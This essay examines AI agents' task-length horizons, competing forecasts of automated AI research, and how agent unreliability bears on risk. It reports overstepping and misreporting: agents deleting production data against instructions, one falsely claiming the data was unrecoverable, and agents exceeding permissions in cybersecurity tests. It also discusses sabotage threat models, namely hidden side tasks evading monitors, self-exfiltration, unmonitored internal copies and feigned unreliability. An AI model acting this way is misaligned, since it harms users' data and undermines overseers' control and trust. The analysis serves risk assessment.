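The argument for a sudden change starts from the fact that a small gain in accuracy at each step greatly increases the length of the task an agent can finish.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Agents' error rate per step keeps halving | On OpenAI's own research tasks, the estimated 80% horizon hardly grew between March and October 2026 |
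| Each halving doubles the length of task they can finish | This assumes independent errors, but real errors cluster, and agents fail some tasks every time |
| Once agents can finish long enough tasks, employers can leave them alone | The longest horizons come from tasks that a program can check, and most work has no such program |
| AI speeds up AI research, so the halvings come faster | Research also needs experiments, and the computing power for them may not grow any faster |

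The objection about independence doesn't by itself imply a long wait. Suppose a company has 100 types of task, and its agent always succeeds at 80 and always fails at 20. Improving the agent's general step accuracy may help little with the 20, because it fails them for particular reasons, such as not knowing what "last contact" means in the company's records. The agent would then improve at one type of task at a time, so the gap would close gradually, though perhaps still quickly.

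Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind is notable because he used to emphasise how much agents would have to learn on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. That progress is good evidence about reasoning and about work with checkable results, but it is weaker evidence for his forecast about every field, because most fields have nothing like a proof checker.

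The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecast dates several times in 2026. It tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland also gave a one-in-ten chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

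In November, METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to revise their forecasts. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a probability of under 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more that month. They now estimate that the speedup is 1.7 times. Most of their methods give 2027 as the date when a company would prefer an automated researcher to its human staff, and one gives mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods start from data about a single company, Anthropic. The group also calls its explanation for the earlier model's failure highly preliminary.

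### A month of work under two doubling times

In a simple extrapolation, these dates depend on the horizon a forecaster starts from. A horizon of *h* hours that doubles every *T* months reaches a working month of 167 hours after *T* × log₂(167/*h*) months.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, has a 50% horizon of roughly 40 hours, or one working week, on METR's tasks. Its 80% horizon is probably about eight hours, based on the usual ratio of one to five. The table uses METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and the older one of seven months. The last two rows start from the horizons implied by OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks in October.

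| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Date if doubling every 3.6 months | Date if doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50%: 40 hours | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| METR's tasks, 80%: 8 hours | 4.4 | December 2027 | March 2029 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 50%: 2 hours 13 minutes | 6.2 | August 2028 | June 2030 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 80%: 16 minutes | 9.3 | July 2029 | March 2032 |

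The dates span five years, although every row describes agents available in the autumn of 2026. The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the doubling time. Starting from the 80% horizon of 26.7 hours that Naam derived from benchmark scores would give June 2027 at the faster rate, more than two years earlier than the date based on OpenAI's own tasks. The date in the last row may also be too early, because it assumes that an 80% horizon that has barely changed will start doubling immediately.

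Doubling times may not stay constant. They could return to seven months, as the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicted. The AI Futures Project takes seriously the possibility that each doubling will instead come faster than the last. If each took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the 4.4 doublings in the second row would take 13 months instead of 16. The difference is small over so short a period, but an endless series of such doublings would take only 36 months, so the curve would reach an infinite horizon in September 2029. Lifland and colleagues say that disagreement about this can lead to vastly different predictions.

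The length of task to aim for is also unclear. Kokotajlo had thought that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. With the four-month doubling time he then favoured, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland and colleagues admit that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough, which is one reason they looked for other methods. A month-long task on METR's scale might also be easier or harder than the previous doublings suggest, since Fithian found that equal multiples of human time don't add equal difficulty for AI.

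### Expecting the gap to last

People who expect a lasting gap point out that most jobs take judgement and learning on the job. Hardly anyone disputes this, but agents can do most of a job even when they lack something it requires. They became useful in programming without learning continually from their work, and they now match professionals on two in five of the freelance projects in one test.

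The next claim is that current methods can't supply what is missing, because reinforcement learning needs an assessment of every attempt, and good assessments of judgement-heavy work are scarce. In 2026, agents improved very quickly at those freelance projects even though only people could judge the results, and this counts against the strongest form of the claim. But METR's staff found none of the evaluations models designed useful, so the scarcity may slow progress without stopping it.

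The argument also holds only if the gap closes slowly, either because new methods take years to invent or because institutions take years to change. OpenAI's research staff took up coding agents within months, but a research laboratory is an easy case, since its staff build the agents and can discard a failed experiment. In 1979 MYCIN chose antibiotics about as well as specialists, but it never entered routine use. Adoption at a bank or a hospital might be closer to that.

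Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan defend the institutional version in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. Most of this could be true even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, because a company might have an automated researcher years before accountants change how they work.

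In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two figures are compatible because a median leaves half the probability for earlier dates. A firm that plans only for 2040 would therefore ignore a roughly 20% chance of a much earlier change.

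The forecasts concern different events, which accounts for some of the distance between their dates:

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
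| OpenAI | A full AI researcher | March 2028, as a company goal |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

OpenAI's date is the least informative of these as a prediction. The company met its goal for a research intern while people still intervened often, and it will presumably also have some freedom to decide what counts as a full researcher.

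### Whether faster AI research needs full autonomy

The earliest dates depend on AI speeding up its own development, which agents might do while people still correct them several times a day. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI's own research as a plausible cause. The threshold doesn't mention autonomy. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on its report about Anthropic, reads that report as showing that the company has already crossed the threshold.

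Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For its report, METR's staff spent eleven weeks on data about benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

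The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so the pace on work that relies heavily on judgement may not have doubled. Most of the evidence METR found most informative is still redacted.

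Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress would require speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and the growth of training runs hasn't changed, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the work, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much work. She then allows for the easiest discoveries running out and arrives at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

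Because the calculation squares its input, a small change in that input has a large effect on the result. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, algorithms need to improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers need to get through only about three times as much work. Self-reports are no more reliable. When Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold gain very unlikely. A METR study published in February measured a gain of only 4% to 20% among programmers, though METR thought this was too low because people who relied on AI were less willing to take part.

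A tenfold gain would also have to come mostly from work that people still lead. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August. If that work took no human time and people did the rest unaided, the company would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a small example of how a better model helps people who stay in charge. METR randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. This was a pilot on one task with an easily measured result, but it shows that AI assistance can improve quickly without autonomy.

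If people still have to do a tenth of the work at the old speed, research can become at most ten times as fast, however good agents are at the rest. Partial autonomy can therefore speed up research moderately, but the most extreme forecasts require agents to take over nearly all the work, including the judgement they are worst at.

METR has also proposed a way to measure what agents achieve without help. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it improves something by as much as people would for the same money. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimates that each further 1% improvement there costs about $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000, the agents had horizons of between $0 and $3,000. The best agent could match a person up to an improvement of about 1.2%, but people would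 do better with a larger budget, possibly because agents find only certain kinds of improvement and soon run out of them.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress in the contest, but the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did. In September, METR (2026) judged the still newer Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because it performed strongly on a budget version of the speedrun. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

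*METR Time Horizons* guessed that doubling research speed inside AI companies would need models with horizons of about six months, which it expected in early 2028 if growth stayed fast. If METR is right about Anthropic, the doubling came more than a year earlier, when public models had horizons of about a week. This suggests that forecasters who wait for full autonomy may date the acceleration too late. But the acceleration won't necessarily keep growing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling achieved through extra labour rules out the strongest claims that experiments already limit research, but that a shortage of computing power could still limit it later.

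Google, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) then reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both reports can be true if the help came recently or replaced work that Google would otherwise have hired more people to do. For the months up to October, though, the index is better evidence than an executive's impression, and it suggests that a company can hand most of its coding to AI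 without speeding up its research.

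## What the gap implies for risk

An agent that can't finish a month of useful work alone probably can't finish a month of harmful work alone either. AI developers have relied on this reasoning when judging how dangerous their models are. But the same unreliability causes accidents when people put agents to work anyway, and it offers little protection against harms that need only one success in many attempts.

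### Unreliability as a safeguard

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might act against its developer's intentions and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not negligible. One reason they judged it low was that the model often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. A model trying to sabotage a company's research over several weeks would have to carry out many steps and hide them all, and such errors would probably expose it. Anthropic (2025) found this strongly reassuring about plans that need long and reliable execution, but less so about harm from a single action.

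A model could in principle pretend to be unreliable. Anthropic thought this very unlikely, because it had trained Opus 4 hard for reliability and because people give less access and less work to a model that seems unreliable. METR (2025) has also assessed the risks of OpenAI models, including whether GPT-5 could contribute to a catastrophic loss of control.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6. The model sometimes got dates wrong, ignored tools it had, or deleted files by accident. Anthropic counted these lapses as indirect evidence that the model couldn't hide a goal across many monitored sessions. In one test, the model had to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main one, and it succeeded 18% of the time. If attempts were independent, it would succeed five times in a row about once in 5,300 tries. Anthropic says that detecting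 even a few clear sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw the model from important uses or modify it heavily.

Anthropic also rated several routes to catastrophe by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult its hardest actions would be. Four of them were:

| Route | Frequency | Difficulty | Reassurance from the model's apparent lack of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing poor safety research | High | Low | Strong |
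| Sabotaging a few well-chosen safety experiments | Low | High | Moderate |
| Copying itself to outside computers and running there | Low | High | Moderate |
| Keeping an unmonitored copy running inside the company | Moderate | High | Moderate |

An AI agent's unreliability reduces risk most for routes to harm that are difficult to carry out. But it may make deliberately poor research harder to detect, because deliberate mistakes are hard to tell apart from the agent's many accidental ones. For that route, Anthropic relied mainly on evidence that the model had no motive to do poor research deliberately.

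The safeguard weakens as agents improve. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% time horizon at at least 16 hours. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) accepted that this model might be able to do every task the harmful plans involve, given enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. Its remaining argument was that the model couldn't do them secretly and get them right the first time. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. It still judged the model riskier than earlier ones, because it was more capable and people used it with less supervision.

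The evidence that AI models can't do researchers' work has also become weaker. Anthropic's February judgement that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a junior researcher rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, though this doesn't mean the risk was high. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy to show the models' limits, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

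That month, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Broadly, agents had exceeded their permissions. Anthropic has since added monitoring, strengthened its training and testing environments, and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

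The half-life model gives a rough idea of how long unreliability might keep protecting people. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, it would take almost two years to go from agents that can complete a harmful plan half the time to agents that can complete it 99% of the time. But nobody would accept a 50% chance of catastrophe, or even a 1% chance, so this protection stops being enough long before agents become reliable.

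### Accidents without an attacker

An agent too unreliable to carry out a plot can still do damage by mistake. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, against instructions, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Rabanser and colleagues also cite a purchase that Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, made without the user's confirmation.

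Similar accidents continued in 2026. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes how an agent in the programming tool Cursor destroyed a company's data in nine seconds that April. In October, an unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge* weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* reports that the makers had to postpone the premiere and lost hundreds of days of work.

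Nine seconds is too short for a person to notice a mistake and stop the agent. In another alleged case, reported in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code deleted more than 450 files a second. Watching an agent does little to prevent accidents this fast. The owner has to limit beforehand what the agent can delete, or keep a backup it can't reach.

Nobody knows how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did harm with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells protection against such accidents. The count also can't be turned into a rate without the total number of tasks. The rate per task may well be falling, since the newest models in the Princeton study broke far fewer rules and serious breaches were rare. Accidents can still become more frequent if use grows faster than the rate falls. If a company's agents cause damage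 in one task in 1,000 and do 1,000 tasks a day, the company has about one accident a day. If the rate then falls to one in 10,000 but the agents do 100,000 tasks a day, the company has about ten accidents a day.

Deleted data is the most visible kind of damage, but inconsistent decisions can also do harm. Princeton CITP's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government by members of the team behind the Princeton study and a colleague, gives the example of an airline's agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and refuses the other two. The airline then enforces its rules at random and may be legally liable. Princeton CITP expects unattended work on critical infrastructure to require between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, and says no current agent comes close.

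Such precautions take little effort and would have prevented many of the worst accidents. That is a good reason to restrict what agents can access, but a weaker one for keeping them out of work altogether. Making agents more reliable would prevent many of the remaining accidents, but it would also remove the protection that developers' risk assessments have relied on.

### When retries make reliability unnecessary

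How much protection unreliability gives depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, and its user can retry without penalty. The chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. If instead a plan has 20 stages, the agent succeeds at each stage 90% of the time, and a single failure ends the plan, the chance of success is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

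One retry at each stage would raise that 12% to 82%, and two would raise it to 98%. A long plan is therefore hard for an unreliable agent only if the agent cannot recover from its failures.

A failed attempt often ends the attack because somebody notices it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and defenders detect and stop the attacker after a share *d* of failures. If the attacker keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped, its chance of eventually succeeding is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

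| Success per attempt | Defenders detect 1% of failures | Defenders detect 10% | Defenders detect 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% | 18% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 67% |

Even a poor agent is dangerous if its failures nearly always go unnoticed. Online fraud is one example, because the sender loses almost nothing when someone ignores a scam message. Another is searching for flaws in software that the attacker can run privately, where nobody else sees the failed attempts. The gap between reasoning and autonomy provides very little protection against such harms.

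The gap gives much more protection against harms that require long concealment, such as staying hidden in a company's network for months or secretly distorting its research. The same is true to some extent of harms that require physical work, such as producing a dangerous substance in a laboratory, because each failure uses up time and materials and may injure somebody.

Retrying doesn't help with a task that a model fails every time. But a criminal can step in whenever an agent gets stuck, just as OpenAI's researchers do. The gap therefore protects people less against misuse than against an AI system acting on its own, with no expert to help it.

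### Incoherent failures and wrong goals

A long run that goes wrong needn't serve any goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by running models many times on the same task and splitting their errors into two parts. Bias is the error in a model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter of individual runs around that average:

error = bias² + variance

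They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are mostly random. Suppose two agents each carry out the overnight migration many times, and a program makes ten checks on every result. The first agent always fails the check on marketing permissions and passes the other nine, as if it had a wrong goal, so its incoherence is 0. The second passes each check in a random 90% of runs, like a careless worker. It makes as many errors on average, but its incoherence is 0.9.

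The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming tasks from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being switched off. Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. The fact that harder tasks take longer doesn't fully explain this result. When the researchers split the runs on each science question or programming task at the median length, the longer runs were about as successful as the shorter ones but more incoherent.

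Larger models weren't consistently more coherent. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as these models grew, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

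Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If so, averaging several answers would help, because it reduces the variance in proportion to their number, but an agent can't average over actions it can't undo.

The conclusion may not extend to the most dangerous failures, for several reasons. One is that the measure partly tracks success. If an agent passes a single check with probability *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the incoherence (variance as a share of their sum) is *p*. An agent that improves from 50% to 90% on every check becomes more incoherent by this measure, even though its results vary less. This effect can't explain the difference between long and short runs, which were about equally successful, but it makes agents of different ability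 hard to compare on programming tasks.

Varied behaviour can also serve a fixed goal. A chess player who opens differently in every game still wants to win. The researchers measured how much a model's answers to open-ended safety questions differed from one another, which can't show whether the answers shared an aim.

The most serious limitation is that nearly all the tasks had a definite target, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful extent. They worry that where developers do reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. Their results therefore provide little evidence about agents trained on work that depends on judgement, where good rewards are hardest to write.

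Some failures in simulations do look purposeful. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe agents that secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Because these scenarios were experimental, they show that models can behave this way but not how often they do in ordinary use.

Anthropic's findings about Opus 4.6 fit neither picture well. The model misbehaved largely because it was overeager and pursued strongly worded instructions too aggressively, which Anthropic explains by the simple goal of finishing the assigned task. An agent that breaks a rule whenever it blocks the task has a consistent bias, even if it has no secret plan. Running it again wouldn't help, because it would tend to break the same rule each time. Similarly, an agent whose goal has drifted may pursue the wrong goal steadily.

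### Discounting agents and trusting them too early

People judge agents largely by what they have seen them do, and that experience soon goes out of date. Suppose a security team last tested an agent a year ago and found that it could do half of all four-hour tasks. At the latest rate of growth in time horizons, the team would now underestimate the time horizon of current agents by a factor of ten. Even forecasters who follow the field closely have had to withdraw predictions within two months. Anthropic's August risk report covered about six months, long enough for horizons to triple at that rate.

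A sudden improvement would make this worse, because after years of clumsy agents people would expect them to be clumsy. The deleted television season is good evidence that companies give agents too much access, but poor evidence that an agent couldn't break into a company, since the attacker might need to succeed only once in 20 attempts.

The opposite mistake is to trust agents too early. A manager may reasonably want to stop checking an agent's work after 50 faultless migrations, even though an agent that fails 6% of the time would manage such a run about once in 22 tries. By the same calculation as for driverless cars, ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 faultless runs. The agent's own confidence offers limited help. Rabanser and colleagues point out that when that confidence doesn't match the agent's actual success rate, people either rely on the agent too much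 or check its work needlessly.

Society can make both mistakes at once, because employers and security planners need different information about the same agent. Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours and a constant risk of failure. It succeeds at least 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes, but it still succeeds 10% of the time on tasks of 133 hours. An employer deciding what to leave unattended should use the 35-minute figure, while a planner worried about attackers who can easily retry should use the 133-hour figure. If both use the 40-hour figure, the employer will trust the agent too much and the planner will underestimate the threat from attackers. The real gap is probably wider, since METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant risk would predict.
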